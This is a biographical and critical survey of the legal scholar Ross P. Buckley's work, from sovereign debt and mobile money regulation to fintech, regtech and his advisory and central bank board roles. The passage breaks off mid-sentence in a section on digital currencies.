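# Ross P. Buckley: legal scholar of international finance, fintech and artificial intelligence in finance

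## Legal training and early work on sovereign debt and financial crises

Ross P. Buckley is an Australian legal scholar who studies the regulation of money and finance. He is a Scientia Professor, a senior research title, at UNSW Sydney (the University of New South Wales). For about two decades he wrote mainly about trade finance, financial crises and sovereign debt (national government debt). He then turned to fintech, the use of technology to deliver financial services, and later to artificial intelligence in finance. Much of his readership comes from his fintech work, most of it written with Douglas Arner and Dirk Zetzsche. On his UNSW staff page, *Scientia Professor Ross Buckley*, he reports over 270,000 downloads from SSRN, an online archive of research papers, and more than 15,000 citations on Google Scholar at the end of 2025. He also describes himself there as the most cited Australian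 legal scholar on Google Scholar.

### Education, practice and university posts

Buckley took degrees in economics and law at the University of Queensland. He then worked as a solicitor at Feez Ruthning in Brisbane and at Deacons in Hong Kong, and later as an associate at Davis Polk & Wardwell on Wall Street. According to an earlier UNSW profile, he worked in banking and finance law for about nine years. He later earned a PhD at UNSW and an LLD, a higher doctorate in law, at the University of Melbourne.

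Buckley's list of academic articles begins in 1992. He spent his early academic career at Bond University, on Queensland's Gold Coast, where he was an associate professor by 1998, according to the author's note to *The Facilitation of the Brady Plan*. By 2003 he was a full professor at Bond's Tim Fischer Centre for Global Trade and Finance, which he also directed. While at Bond he won the Fulbright Commission's Coral Sea Scholarship, which he held at Yale Law School. He joined the UNSW law faculty in January 2007 and later held a chair in international finance law there. A second Fulbright award took him to Duke University's Global Capital Markets Centre for three months in 2011.

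### Letters of credit and the trade in bad loans

Buckley's early writing dealt with documentary credits, also called letters of credit. In a documentary credit, a bank promises to pay an exporter who presents the agreed documents, typically an invoice and proof of shipment, even if the buyer and seller disagree about the goods. The exporter does not have to rely on a distant buyer's solvency, but a dishonest seller can ship worthless goods and still present documents that meet the requirements. With Xiang Gao, Buckley published three articles on the law of these credits in 2002 and 2003, two of them on the rule that allows payment to be stopped for fraud. His paper on the 1993 revision of the standard international rules for documentary credits won first prize in the Australian Banking Law Association's research competition.

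Buckley's larger project in the 1990s was a history of the market in which banks sold loans they had made to developing countries. Before 1970 foreign capital had reached Latin America mainly through bonds, direct investment, official loans and suppliers' credits, so a default hurt many scattered investors but did not threaten the banking system. Commercial banks then took over the lending. In *Debt-for-Development Exchanges*, a volume he edited in 2011, Buckley writes that seventeen highly indebted countries owed US$76.6 billion in 1975 and US$276.5 billion in 1982. Mexico suspended principal payments in August 1982, and within fifteen months 27 countries had rescheduled their debts or were doing so.

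The banks were left with loans worth less than their face value, and at first they swapped them with each other. A US bank might give a German bank its Polish loans and take Latin American loans in return, so each could concentrate on the region it knew best. After some months, a few banks began selling theirs at a loss. Some sold Argentine loans in 1983 at a discount of 15 or 20 per cent, which later looked like a good price.

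In *The Transformative Potential of a Secondary Market* (1998), Buckley explained that the trade in emerging markets debt deserved lawyers' attention because it let banks rearrange their holdings and supplied the discounted debt for buy-backs and debt–equity swaps. In a debt–equity swap, an investor gives up a government's foreign debt in return for local currency to invest in the country. His sequel, *The Facilitation of the Brady Plan*, covered 1989 to 1993 and found that the market was important mainly because it helped that plan, under which banks exchanged their loans for tradable bonds with principal or interest cut by 35 per cent. He gathered the research into a book, *Emerging Markets Debt* (1999), which its publisher described as the first detailed study of the market. A later article, *A Force for Globalization* (2007), traced the trade up to 1999 as it merged with ordinary financial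 markets.

### A bankruptcy procedure for states

Walter Wriston, the chairman of Citibank, had assured bankers in the lending boom that countries never go bankrupt. Buckley (2003), in *Sovereign Bankruptcy*, called him "legally quite correct and substantively spectacularly wrong". No body of law allows a state to become bankrupt, yet states do run out of money. Buckley argued that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) can then only allow a destructive default, as in Argentina in 2001, or organise a massive bail-out, as in East Asia in 1997.

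Part of his case rests on fairness. A government that cannot pay its debts can still raise taxes and cut spending on health, schools and food, so the poorest citizens end up servicing the loans. Buckley cited a UNICEF estimate that in the late 1980s the debt crisis and its management were killing over 500,000 young children a year in Africa and Latin America. He compared the position of such countries to being in a debtors' prison.

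Buckley also argued that a bankruptcy law for states would make crises rarer as well as easier to resolve. He thought this argument might be even more important, and complained that the literature on insolvency had missed it. A bank that lends carelessly to a company loses its money when the company fails, so it has reason to examine the borrower closely, whereas a bank that lends to a state expects the state to repay it by imposing hardship on its people. Without the prospect of loss, Buckley argued, banks lend too much. David Rockefeller, the chairman of Chase Manhattan, warned as early as 1974 that the flow of loans could not last, but bankers preferred Wriston's view. Buckley claims they would have listened to Rockefeller if they had stood to lose billions.

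The procedure he favoured follows Chapter 9 of the US Bankruptcy Code, which governs the insolvency of towns and other local authorities. He took the design largely from the economist Kunibert Raffer and from the Jubilee debt campaign. It would run as follows:

- A state that cannot service its debts files for protection, after reaching agreement with its creditors or trying and failing to do so. The test of inability is whether the state can still secure certain minimum human rights for its people.
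- Filing halts creditors' claims for a period.
- The creditors appoint two members of a tribunal and the debtor appoints two. These four choose a fifth to preside.
- The tribunal applies rules settled in advance. In a later article Buckley spelled out the aim: enough debt relief for the state to service what remains and still meet its people's basic rights.

A treaty and a permanent court would take years, so Buckley proposed a separate tribunal for each case, starting with a very small debtor such as a Pacific island state. He accepted that no creditor would trust an untried process with a debt as large as Argentina's, which had defaulted on about US$132 billion. He also distinguished his scheme from the Sovereign Debt Restructuring Mechanism, which the IMF proposed in 2001 and shelved in 2003. That mechanism would have let a majority of creditors bind the rest, which speeds up negotiation,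 but he thought it was unlikely to deliver enough relief.

Bankers raised the main objection. William Rhodes of Citibank, whom Buckley described as the world's most experienced banker in such restructurings, said that a formal mechanism would unsettle markets even if no state used it, deterring lenders and raising borrowing costs for the countries it was meant to help. "This is nonsense", Buckley replied. He argued that national bankruptcy laws attract lenders by making lending more predictable, and he saw no reason for the international market to behave differently. He added that banks had misjudged their interests before. They resisted the Brady Plan until their regulators forced them into it, and then did very well from it.

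The reply is less complete than its tone suggests. Buckley wanted the procedure partly because lenders who could lose money would lend less to countries with weak credit, which he considered a benefit. Rhodes expected a similar effect but considered it a drawback. The dispute is whether poor countries would gain more from fewer crises than they would lose from reduced lending. Growth and capital returned to Latin America after the Brady Plan, which supports Buckley's view of the value of debt relief. The plan is weaker evidence about a tribunal, because the banks agreed to its terms, however reluctantly.

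*Sovereign Bankruptcy Hydraulics*, an article in a US law journal, questions the analogy between sovereign and ordinary bankruptcy, pointing out that powers such as selling assets and rejecting burdensome contracts are largely irrelevant to states. Buckley conceded in *Reconceptualising the Regulation of Global Finance* (2016) that nobody can liquidate a country, and used "bankruptcy" more narrowly, as shorthand for a rule-bound process that ends in compulsory debt relief. This is also why he preferred Chapter 9 to the better-known Chapter 11, which was written for companies.

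In September 2014 the United Nations General Assembly voted by 124 to 11, with 41 abstentions, to begin negotiating a treaty on sovereign debt restructuring. The vote followed US court rulings in favour of a fund that had bought Argentine debt at 20 to 25 cents on the dollar and sued for the full amount. Buckley welcomed the vote as a vital first step, but noted that the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Germany, Canada and Australia had all opposed it. New York and English law govern most such loans, so a treaty without the United States and the United Kingdom could do little. The process produced general principles but no bankruptcy regime.

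### Debt-for-development exchanges

Buckley also worked on debt-for-development exchanges, a smaller remedy that needs no treaty. In these exchanges, a creditor cancels part of a debt on condition that the debtor government spends an agreed sum on development at home. They grew out of the market in discounted bank loans, which he had studied. From 1987, environmental groups and other charities bought these loans and handed them to the debtor government, which in return spent local currency on conservation or similar projects. Most exchanges now take place directly between two governments.

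In Australia's first debt exchange, which the two governments put into effect in mid-2010, Australia cancelled A$75 million of its loans to Indonesia. In return, Indonesia agreed to pay half that sum, A$37.5 million, to the Global Fund, an international body that finances work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, for use against tuberculosis in Indonesia. Leaving interest aside, the exchange saved Indonesia's treasury A$37.5 million, assuming Indonesia would otherwise have repaid the loans in full.

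Buckley traced the policy to years of campaigning. He and Steven Freeland wrote a submission to the Australian Treasury in 2003 at the suggestion of Bill Walker of the campaign group Jubilee Australia. The Labor Party later adopted a debt-for-development exchange with Indonesia as policy and won office in November 2007. Buckley gave most of the credit to the campaigners and thought it almost inconceivable that his research would have moved the government without them. *Debt-for-development exchanges in Australia* (Fletcher and Webb, 2012) also presents the deal as a success for activists, though Fletcher and Webb had both campaigned for it at Jubilee Australia.

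The sums have stayed modest. According to an estimate that Buckley quotes, exchanges had cancelled US$5.7 billion of debt by 2007 and funded US$3.6 billion of projects, or about 63 cents of spending for each dollar cancelled. Twenty years of exchanges had removed debt equal to roughly 2 per cent of what the seventeen countries owed in 1982. Some contributors to Buckley's edited volume raise doubts. Joffre Balce asks whether exchanges, however useful individually, keep poor countries dependent on foreign finance. Jürgen Kaiser considers debts that a country arguably should never have had to repay, and accepts that exchanging them may still be better than servicing them. The technique remains in use. *Debt-for-Development Swaps, a Restructuring Tool for Development* (Olivares-Caminal, Bustillo and Medrano-Marcos, 2025) presents it as a way for governments to reduce their debt burden.

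### Why regulation kept failing

The global financial crisis of 2008 caused problems in rich countries like those Buckley had studied in poor ones. Around then, he began a long collaboration with Douglas Arner, who was at the University of Hong Kong. Their first joint article appeared in 2010, and they summarised it for an international law blog in *Redesigning the Architecture of the International Financial System* (Arner and Buckley, 2011). They followed it with a book, *From Crisis to Crisis* (Buckley and Arner, 2011), which covers the debt crisis of 1982, the Brady Plan, the Asian crisis of 1997 and the years after.

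*From crisis to crisis* argues, according to its catalogue summary, that the same misconceived policy responses followed each crisis and paved the way for the next. The book traces the trouble to a system built on the free movement of capital between countries. Its opening chapter, *History of the Global Financial System*, faults the reforms after 2008 for involving little thinking beyond the assumptions that had produced the crash.

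In other writings, Buckley explained how international finance came to lack institutions that every national system relies on. When John Maynard Keynes and Harry Dexter White designed the post-war economic order in the 1940s, they meant to free trade and keep finance national. That design broke down after the United States left the gold standard in 1971. Finance became global, but nobody created an international regulator, bankruptcy law or lender of last resort, which supplies emergency cash in a panic. Buckley argued that the IMF does not serve as a lender of last resort because it lacks the money to calm markets and often acts too slowly. Governments then dealt with the latest crisis without filling these gaps.

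The crises differed, which makes them hard to explain with a single cause. Buckley blamed the 1982 crisis on borrowing to consume, whereas the East Asian governments of 1997 had prudent budgets. The East Asian crisis came from fixed exchange rates, weakly supervised local banks and markets opened too early. In Argentina, corruption and a currency pegged to the dollar also contributed. Buckley found that too much foreign capital had flowed in before each crisis, and his thesis is most convincing when limited to that finding.

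The 2016 article turned from states to banks, and several of its concerns, including opacity, return in his later work. Before 2008, investors bought collateralised debt obligations, securities built from bundles of loans, without fully understanding the risks. They relied on credit ratings from agencies paid by the sellers. Buckley argued that rules that depend on disclosure fail when buyers cannot understand what sellers disclose. He wanted investors to pay for ratings again, as they had until the 1970s.

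Another concern is that those who took risks were rewarded without bearing the losses. Bankers drew most of their pay as annual bonuses, and banks held little capital, knowing that taxpayers would rescue them. This is also an old complaint about sovereign lending.

The article also discussed computer trading, which drove about 85 per cent of US share trading by the estimate Buckley used. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index fell 998.5 points and over 300 stocks lost more than half their value. Some twenty minutes later, a rally recovered about 600 points. US regulators named high-speed algorithmic trading among the main causes. Five years after the article, Buckley and three co-authors raised the same concerns about opacity and responsibility in artificial intelligence, and asked which manager should be responsible for a system that nobody fully understands.

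## From mobile money to fintech and regtech

In the 2010s Buckley turned from government debt to financial services for people who had never had a bank account. According to his UNSW profile, he spent six years leading two successive projects on mobile phone financial services in developing countries. He worked with three or four researchers and was supported by the United Nations Capital Development Fund (UNCDF), an agency that promotes finance in the poorest countries. Many of the companies offering these services were not banks, so banking law did not cover them. Buckley and his co-authors described the same gap in regulation in their later articles on fintech, first for start-ups and then for some of the world's largest technology companies.

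### Protecting customers' money on a phone

Mobile money is electronic value that a customer buys with cash, keeps in an account on a phone and can turn back into cash. The customer usually pays an agent, such as a shopkeeper or a petrol station, and can then send money to other users by phone. The best-known service, M-PESA, is run by the telephone company Safaricom and began in Kenya in 2007. Within five years it had 15 million users, more than half of Kenya's adults.

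The legal difficulty is protecting the cash that customers hand over. Greenacre and Buckley (2014), in *Using Trusts to Protect Mobile Money Customers*, explained that capital requirements and limits on borrowing make bank deposits safer, but these rules do not normally apply to a phone company, which does not lend the money on. Yet the company legally owns the account that holds the cash. If it becomes insolvent, its creditors may be able to take the money. If it has spent part of the money on running costs, it cannot pay everyone who wants cash back. Its staff may also steal it. In May 2012 it emerged that employees of MTN Uganda had taken about US$3.5 million from an account for payments that had not gone through.

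Greenacre and Buckley recommended a trust, a device of English law in which one party holds property for the benefit of another. The provider declares that it holds the cash for its customers, so the provider's creditors cannot claim the money. The trust deed obliges the provider to keep a dollar of cash for every dollar of electronic money, and forbids it to spend the fund or borrow against it. The deed can also require the provider to audit the accounts and to spread the money over several banks. Safaricom at first kept all its customers' money in one bank account, but opened others as M-PESA grew.

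The beneficiaries of a trust ordinarily enforce it by suing a trustee who breaks its terms. Greenacre and Buckley thought this unrealistic for people using formal finance for the first time. They wanted the regulator to act as a "Protector", a role familiar from offshore trusts, and to inspect the accounts and enforce the deed on the customers' behalf. The role does not fit a public body neatly, because protectors are normally private parties and the law has not settled whether they owe beneficiaries a trustee's strict duty of loyalty. Greenacre and Buckley argued that the deed could exclude this duty unless legislation imposed it, and they called for more research on the role.

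Countries with civil law systems, which descend from continental European codes, generally lack the trust. The UNSW briefing note *Protecting Customers' Mobile Money Funds in Civil Law Jurisdictions* compared three substitutes: fiduciary transactions, mandate contracts, and direct regulation or insurance. It found none sufficient alone and recommended a mixture. The team also studied individual countries. In *The Regulation of Mobile Money in Malawi* (2015), Buckley, Greenacre and Malady called for regulation that lets useful services grow ("enabling") and matches the burden of the rules to the risk ("proportionate"). Proportionality became a regular theme of the fintech articles.

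A trust can also earn income for customers. According to a UNCDF (2015) briefing produced with UNSW, Tigo Tanzania said in September 2014 that it would share the US$8.7 million its trust had earned among 3.5 million customers and agents, or about US$2.50 each.

Buckley states on his UNSW profile that the laws of countries including Fiji, Peru, Taiwan and Timor-Leste now reflect his team's findings. Evidence from the Pacific suggests that a trust rule is not enough on its own. The Alliance for Financial Inclusion (AFI), a network of central banks and financial regulators, reviewed the rules of its Pacific island members in *Protecting Customer Funds in Mobile Money Schemes* (2025). These countries require providers to keep customers' money in bank trust accounts, but AFI gave their rules 3 out of 10, compared with 9 for Kenya and Tanzania. It found weaknesses in diversification, legal enforceability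 and planning for a provider's failure. The 2014 article had covered the first two.

A sound trust preserves customers' cash, but it does not keep the payment system running. Greenacre (2020), in *New thinking for institutional distress of mobile money firms*, described how Uganda's government shut down mobile money for several days in 2016, leaving people unable to pay school fees and electricity bills. By 2020 the industry had over a billion accounts in 95 developing countries.

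### The eras of fintech

Mobile money was one case of a wider change in who provides financial services. Arner, Barberis and Buckley, in *The Evolution of FinTech*, placed that change in a history of 150 years. They circulated the paper in October 2015 and published it in the *Georgetown Journal of International Law* in 2016. The working paper divides the history into three eras:

- FinTech 1.0 runs from 1866 to 1987. It opens with the first successful transatlantic telegraph cable, which helped to create a global financial market. Finance depended on technology throughout, but remained largely an analogue business, at least in the public's eyes.
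- FinTech 2.0 runs from 1987 to 2008. By 1987 finance in rich countries had become digital, and that year's stock market crash revealed how closely technology had tied national markets together. Banks and other regulated firms still provided most of the services.
- FinTech 3.0 begins in 2008. Start-ups and technology companies now sell financial services directly to businesses and the public.

Buckley and his co-authors gave several reasons for the break in 2008. The financial crisis damaged trust in banks and put many trained finance workers out of work. Stricter capital rules then made small loans less attractive to banks, while governments wanted new sources of money for small businesses. A 2015 survey they cited put Americans' trust in Citibank at 37 per cent and in Amazon at 71 per cent.

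Asia and Africa did not fit this account, so they received a separate label, FinTech 3.5. The main impulse there was economic development, in places with few bank branches and many phones. China had 7.7 commercial bank branches per 100,000 people, compared with 35.2 in the United States. It also had more than 2,000 online peer-to-peer lending platforms. In Africa, phone companies led the development of fintech.

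The scheme has spread widely, and the article had more than 3,500 citations on Google Scholar at the start of January 2026. The scheme is rather loose as history because its boundaries rest on different tests. The 1866 boundary is based on an invention, the 1987 boundary on a market crash and the 2008 boundary on a change of supplier, while 3.5 describes a pair of regions more than a period. The 1987 boundary is the hardest to defend, because the working paper treats the years from 1967, when Barclays installed the first cash machine, to 1987 as the time when finance turned digital. A boundary at 1967 would work about as well, and the legal argument needs only the 2008 boundary.

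That argument concerns when to regulate. Online banking began in the United States in 1980, yet a senior Hong Kong regulator, David Carse, was still working out a framework for it in a speech in 1999. Arner and his co-authors considered such delays normal and often useful, since early rules can stifle a new industry. But Carse had assumed that only licensed institutions would offer the service, and after 2008 regulators could no longer assume this. Arner and his co-authors suggested that small firms face rules on conduct, and that firms above a size threshold also face rules on financial soundness. The abstract of the published *Evolution of FinTech* opposes regulation that comes too early or is too rigid.

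### Regulation built on data

*FinTech, RegTech, and the Reconceptualization of Financial Regulation* (Arner, Barberis and Buckley, 2017) starts from the premise that if finance runs on data, regulators who rely on periodic reports will struggle to follow it. It opens with Andy Haldane, then chief economist of the Bank of England, imagining himself in a *Star Trek* chair, watching the world's flows of money on a bank of monitors almost as they happened.

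Regtech is the use of technology to comply with, monitor or enforce regulation. It arose because banks needed cheaper ways to comply. They had paid over US$200 billion in fines since the 2008 crisis, and new laws required them to report far more information. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority described regtech as a subset of fintech, but Arner and his co-authors rejected this as too narrow. They argued that start-ups had driven fintech, whereas regtech grew from the demands of regulators, and that regtech could be used outside finance, for example to check companies' pollution or track airliners.

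They also divided regtech into stages. RegTech 1.0 covers the period before 2008. In RegTech 2.0, firms automate existing compliance work and regulators begin to use similar tools. Buckley and his co-authors were most interested in RegTech 3.0, in which governments redesign the rules themselves around data. They expected a shift from "know your customer", the current requirement that banks check who their clients are, to "know your data", in which supervisors would examine how firms gather and use information and whether their algorithms comply with the law. Supervisors could then spot trouble as it developed, whereas today they mostly punish it afterwards.

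India was their most concrete example. Its "India Stack" began with a biometric identity system that had enrolled over a billion people since 2010. The government then added bank accounts for welfare payments, more than 200 million by the time of the article, followed by a common payment system. A final layer lets people store their financial records and share them with a provider for verification. Together, these let a new lender identify customers without building its own branch network.

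The authors also wanted regulators to test such ideas in "regulatory sandboxes", which let firms try out products on a limited scale under relaxed rules. The UK had just opened one, and the authors thought its greatest potential might lie in testing new methods of regulation.

Their own account of the 2008 crisis weakens their case. They blamed the crisis partly on excessive reliance on banks' internal quantitative risk systems, and a regulator that depends on automated analysis could make a similar mistake. Part of their answer is that supervisors with direct access to a firm's data can form their own view and need not trust the firm's account of itself. This helps with self-serving reports, but less so if the regulator's model shares the industry's blind spots, as models built on the same data may well do. The authors acknowledged that full automation was not yet feasible and that regulators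 might lack the capacity to handle so much data.

Saule Omarova, an American scholar of financial regulation, wanted reform to begin with the large-scale structure of finance. In *Technology v. Technocracy* (2020) she outlined options aimed at that structure rather than at individual transactions. From that standpoint, better monitoring is secondary, because a regulator can watch a badly designed system in real time without fixing its design. Buckley and his co-authors partly share the concern. In *The Future of Data Driven Finance*, a summary of later research, Zetzsche, Arner and colleagues wrote that societies must decide what role to allow data companies, but they still held that digital finance requires regtech.

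That research focused on Europe. *The Future of Data-Driven Finance and RegTech* (Arner, Zetzsche and colleagues, 2020) examined four sets of rules, on financial reporting, data protection, open banking (which lets customers share their bank data with other firms) and digital identity. Legislators had adopted the four sets for separate reasons but, according to UNSW's summary of the research, European reforms had "unintentionally driven" firms and regulators towards regtech. This supports the prediction that regtech would spread, but does not show that the resulting regulation works better.

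### When a data company becomes a financial one

The 2015 history had grouped start-ups with established technology companies, but *From FinTech to TechFin* (Zetzsche, Buckley and colleagues, 2018) separated them. A fintech start-up looks for something that banks do badly and tries to do it better. A TechFin already has millions of customers from shopping, search, social media or phone services, and uses what it knows about them to enter finance. People often credit the word TechFin to Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, but Zetzsche, Buckley and colleagues doubted that he coined it. They noted that some earlier writers had used it for established financial firms that adopt technology, which is almost the opposite meaning.

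In *From FinTech to TechFin*, a talk in Luxembourg, Buckley (2017) argued that whoever knows most about you is best placed to price your loan or insurance, and that this had traditionally been your bank. He suggested that open banking, which banks opposed, might save them by forcing them to take data seriously.

The article describes a typical path in three stages. The company first sells its data to financial firms or connects them with its customers. It then uses the data in its own decisions, as Amazon does when it lends to small sellers on its site. Finally, it offers financial services widely and competes with banks. This last step can be quick. Alibaba's money market fund, Yu'e Bao, opened in June 2013 and became the world's fourth largest within nine months, according to the four authors' summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *How to Regulate TechFins and Data-Based Finance* (2017), and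 the largest in less than four years.

Financial law may not apply to a TechFin until the final stage. A firm usually needs a licence when it takes deposits, pools clients' assets or solicits business. A TechFin can gain great influence over lending without doing any of these, because it seeks data from its customers, who often approach it themselves. Buckley and his co-authors therefore proposed that regulators track data as well as money. They had two main concerns. An algorithm may unintentionally treat people differently by race or another protected characteristic, since such traits can correlate with income or repayment. And a bank that reaches its clients mainly through one technology company cannot easily replace that company, so a failure at the company could spread.

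The authors considered several remedies and judged most of them inadequate. Requiring every firm that analyses data to hold a licence would stifle useful services, including loans to small businesses that Chinese banks had neglected. Stretching existing legal definitions would lead to years of litigation. Making TechFins liable for damages would do little for vulnerable customers, because "the poor rarely sue". Greenacre and Buckley had reasoned similarly about mobile money when they asked the regulator to enforce the trust.

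They settled on regulation that increases with a company's size. A company that uses data for financial services would report what it gathers, where its clients are and to whom it supplies the data. If it refused, the regulator could bar it from using data from the regulator's country. Firms below a generous threshold would be exempt. Above the threshold, regulators could inspect business models and algorithms for unsound methods and discrimination. Once a company became important to the stability of the financial system, regulators could make it separate its financial business from the rest, and could shut that business down or appoint someone to run it.

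The threshold is the least developed part. Buckley and his co-authors illustrated it by multiplying 25,000 data points per person by 400,000 people to reach 10 billion. They called the first figure arbitrary and took it from a remark by Ma about how much Alibaba knew about each client. A firm can easily manipulate a count of data points by recording the same facts in more or fewer fields, and a small amount of payment history may reveal more than a great deal of browsing. The other suggested measure, the share of a market's population that the company covers, would be simpler to verify. Neither measures how far lenders depend on the data, and that dependence is what makes a TechFin risky to the system.

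### Ledgers, coin offerings and a three-way partnership

A distributed ledger is a record that many computers keep at once; blockchains, which underlie cryptocurrencies, are the best-known kind. In a 2018 article, Zetzsche, Buckley and Arner concluded that sharing control of a ledger does not remove legal responsibility, and that the parties who run one together may be jointly liable for the losses it causes. Their 2019 article with Linus Föhr examined initial coin offerings, in which ventures raise money by selling digital tokens. More than half of the offering documents they studied either did not identify the people behind the venture or gave no contact details. Buckley had made a related complaint about the securities sold before 2008, though those investors had received disclosure that they could not understand.

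Most of this work came from a partnership across three jurisdictions. Arner has taught at the University of Hong Kong since 2000 and specialises in financial law and economic development. Zetzsche holds a chair in financial law at the University of Luxembourg, with a focus on inclusive finance, and directs a business law centre in Düsseldorf. Barberis, who joined them on several papers, founded a fintech accelerator, a programme that helps start-ups grow. Research councils in Australia, Hong Kong and Luxembourg helped fund the TechFin article.

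It is hard to tell from outside who contributed what. Arner is listed first on the history and the regtech article, and Zetzsche on the TechFin article, but the University of Luxembourg's record of *From FinTech to TechFin* lists all four authors as equal contributors. The contents offer some clues. The Chinese cases match Arner and Barberis's earlier writing on fintech in China, the examples from German and European law match Zetzsche's field, and the passages on M-PESA match Buckley's projects. The partnership extended to teaching. In *Regulation of Mobile Money*, a set of slides for a University of Hong Kong online course, Buckley presented the trust model, with the central bank as Protector.

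Buckley writes on his UNSW profile, which dates from after July 2023, that SSRN users download his fintech research more often than that of any other legal scholar in the world. An outside bibliometric analysis of fintech research, published by Hannah Biju and colleagues in *Discover Sustainability* in April 2024, found that he had the strongest co-citation links of any author, meaning that later papers frequently cite his work together with that of others in the field. These figures measure attention, much of which he shares with his co-authors. Google Scholar credits every co-author with all of an article's citations, so the 3,500 citations of *The Evolution of FinTech* also count in full for Arner and Barberis.

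## Chairs, research funding and advice to regulators

From 2013 Buckley took on a growing number of outside roles alongside his research. A law firm sponsored his university chair for ten years, and the legal arm of the accounting firm KPMG became a co-sponsor halfway through. From 2020 a public fellowship paid for his largest project. He also advised one Australian regulator and served as a decision-maker at another.

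### The sponsored chair

UNSW made Buckley a Scientia Professor in 2013, a title it gives to professors with outstanding research records. The title has no sponsor or set subject, and Buckley still holds it.

In the same year he took up a new chair in international finance law. King & Wood Mallesons, an international law firm, sponsored it in partnership with the Centre for International Finance and Regulation (CIFR), a research centre at UNSW Law. According to UNSW's *New Chair in International Finance & Regulation*, the arrangement made the firm the only legal partner of CIFR, whose other partners included Macquarie Group, Commonwealth Bank and KPMG. Buckley praised the firm for looking beyond applying the law and seeking "to shape law and policy, here and in our region".

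KPMG Law became the second sponsor in 2018, under a five-year agreement, and the post became the KPMG Law – KWM Chair in Disruptive Innovation and Law. The firms' reasons were partly commercial. In King & Wood Mallesons' *KWM and KPMG Law to jointly support UNSW Sydney Chair*, Berkeley Cox, its chief executive partner in Australia, said the firm wanted to understand how new law affected its clients, and spoke of helping to shape that law. Stuart Fuller of KPMG Law said that both his firm and its clients had to grow amid disruption. The firms called their investment significant but gave no figure.

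Buckley had already moved into fintech before the new title. He and his co-authors had circulated their history of fintech in 2015, so KPMG Law's money cannot explain the move. The chair ended in 2023.

### The Laureate Fellowship

The Australian Research Council (ARC), which distributes government research grants, awarded Buckley a Laureate Fellowship in 2020. The ARC's *2020 Laureate Profile* puts the funding at A$2,634,900. The project is about how Australia should change its laws and how it regulates as companies gather more data and analyse it with algorithms. The project summary promised "a substantial lift in economic growth", better cybersecurity and stronger consumer protection. It also predicted that the reforms would have good prospects because both main parties would largely support them. These were hopes stated at the outset, and the growth claim in particular would be very hard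 to test.

Buckley has given three end dates for the fellowship. His older UNSW profile has 2025 in the list of grants and 2026 in the biography, and his newer UNSW page has 2027. He still described himself as a Laureate Fellow in July 2026, which rules out 2025, and 2027 is the best guide because he gave it most recently. The newer page also calls the fellowship a $3.7 million project. That is about A$1.1 million more than the ARC's figure and may include money from other sources.

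His description of the subject has also narrowed, from regulating "the rise of data and its analysis" to the rise of fintech. His publications during the fellowship include an article on artificial intelligence in finance and a 2024 book on customer data sharing, a subject close to Australia's Consumer Data Right, which lets customers tell a company to pass their data to another firm. More recently he has written about digital money. The fellowship also funds doctoral scholarships.

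### Advising the securities regulator

Buckley has chaired the Digital Finance Advisory Panel of the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the country's securities and conduct regulator, since 2017. ASIC set up the panel in 2015 and meets with it every quarter to hear about developments in fintech and regtech. The panel informs ASIC, which makes the decisions.

ASIC's *Innovation Hub engagement and events* lists ten members of its digital finance panel, of whom Buckley is the only academic. The others come from the industry or its associations, and include two founders of a decentralised finance association and the former chief executive of BTC Markets, a cryptocurrency exchange. The Treasury, the Reserve Bank and four other public bodies send observers. ASIC consults consumer groups through a separate panel, so the digital finance panel's chair hears mostly from people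 who want the industry to grow. An academic chair can be useful if he is willing to question them.

He also belongs to the ASIC Consultative Panel, which comments on proposed regulatory changes and contributes to the regulator's planning. ASIC's *External panels* lists him as a current member, serving in a personal capacity. In 2025 he joined two more ASIC groups, one on simplifying regulation and one on public and private markets. The Reserve Bank still listed him as a member of both in September 2025.

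### A vote on payments policy

Buckley's most powerful post is on the Payments System Board of the Reserve Bank of Australia (RBA), the central bank. Jim Chalmers, the Treasurer, appointed him part-time by signing the Australian Government's *Reserve Bank (Payments System Board Member) Appointments (No. 1) 2023* (2023) on 26 July 2023. His term runs from 1 August 2023 to 31 July 2028, so he still holds the seat in December 2026. The Australian Treasury's announcement, *Payments System Board appointments* (2023), mentioned his advice to the Asian Development Bank and to government departments in Australia and Asia.

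The Payments System Board decides how the RBA uses its legal powers over payments. The RBA can "designate" a payment system, such as a card network, and then set standards and access rules for it. The RBA also supervises the facilities that complete trades in financial markets. The Board must use these powers to control risk and promote efficiency and competition. According to the RBA's *About the Payments System Board*, it has up to eight members: the Governor, who chairs it, one representative each from the RBA and APRA, the prudential regulator, and up to five people chosen by the Treasurer. The Board decides by a majority of members present, and the Governor has a casting vote. Buckley attended all four meetings in 2024/25.

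Buckley has no say over interest rates. A separate Monetary Policy Board sets them, and the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Statutory Appointments* does not list him as a member. An author note by Arizent, a financial publisher, calls him "a board member of Australia's central bank", which could easily suggest that he helps set rates.

After a review of card costs, the Board decided to end surcharges on eftpos, Mastercard and Visa payments from October 2026, Electronic Payments International reported. For more than two decades, the rules had let shops pass on the cost of accepting cards to steer customers towards cheaper ways to pay, but the Board concluded that this no longer worked. The decision was collective and does not show how Buckley voted.

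### Consulting and influence on law

Buckley says on his UNSW profile that he often consults for the Asian Development Bank. He also lists work for government bodies in Indonesia, Malawi, Nepal, Solomon Islands, Timor-Leste and Vietnam, and for the Australian Taxation Office. His American clients have included the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Department of Justice. He and his team have trained financial regulators in West Africa, Nepal and six Pacific and South-East Asian countries.

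The effects of this work are harder to show. Buckley says that several countries' laws reflect his team's findings, but he does not identify the statutes. UNSW made a similar claim about Africa, Asia and the Pacific when it announced the 2018 chair, but it used nearly the same words as his profile, so the announcement adds no independent support.

The Pacific trust rules match what Greenacre and Buckley recommended in 2014, but a government could have copied the idea from Kenya, where M-PESA had already used a trust for years. Proving that the research influenced the rules would require more specific evidence, such as a consultation paper that credits the team or a clause that follows its draft.

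Official reports provide the clearest evidence that people who advise governments have used Buckley's research. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, cited his joint work in its 2017 report on fintech and financial stability. A World Bank guide to building regulatory sandboxes also cites it. These citations do not show that any government changed a rule because of the research.

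### Which digital money will last

In 2020 the ARC described Buckley as "fascinated by central bank digital currencies" (CBDCs), which are electronic forms of national money that central banks issue. He had already written about them with Anton Didenko of UNSW. By 2026 he expected a different kind of digital money to prevail.

His starting point is international payments. In *The Contest Between Central Bank Digital Currencies, Stablecoins and Tokenised Deposits*, Buckley observed that many countries now have almost instant payments at home, while money sent abroad still passes through a chain of banks. Each bank in the chain adds delay and expense. Three kinds of digital money might replace this arrangement:

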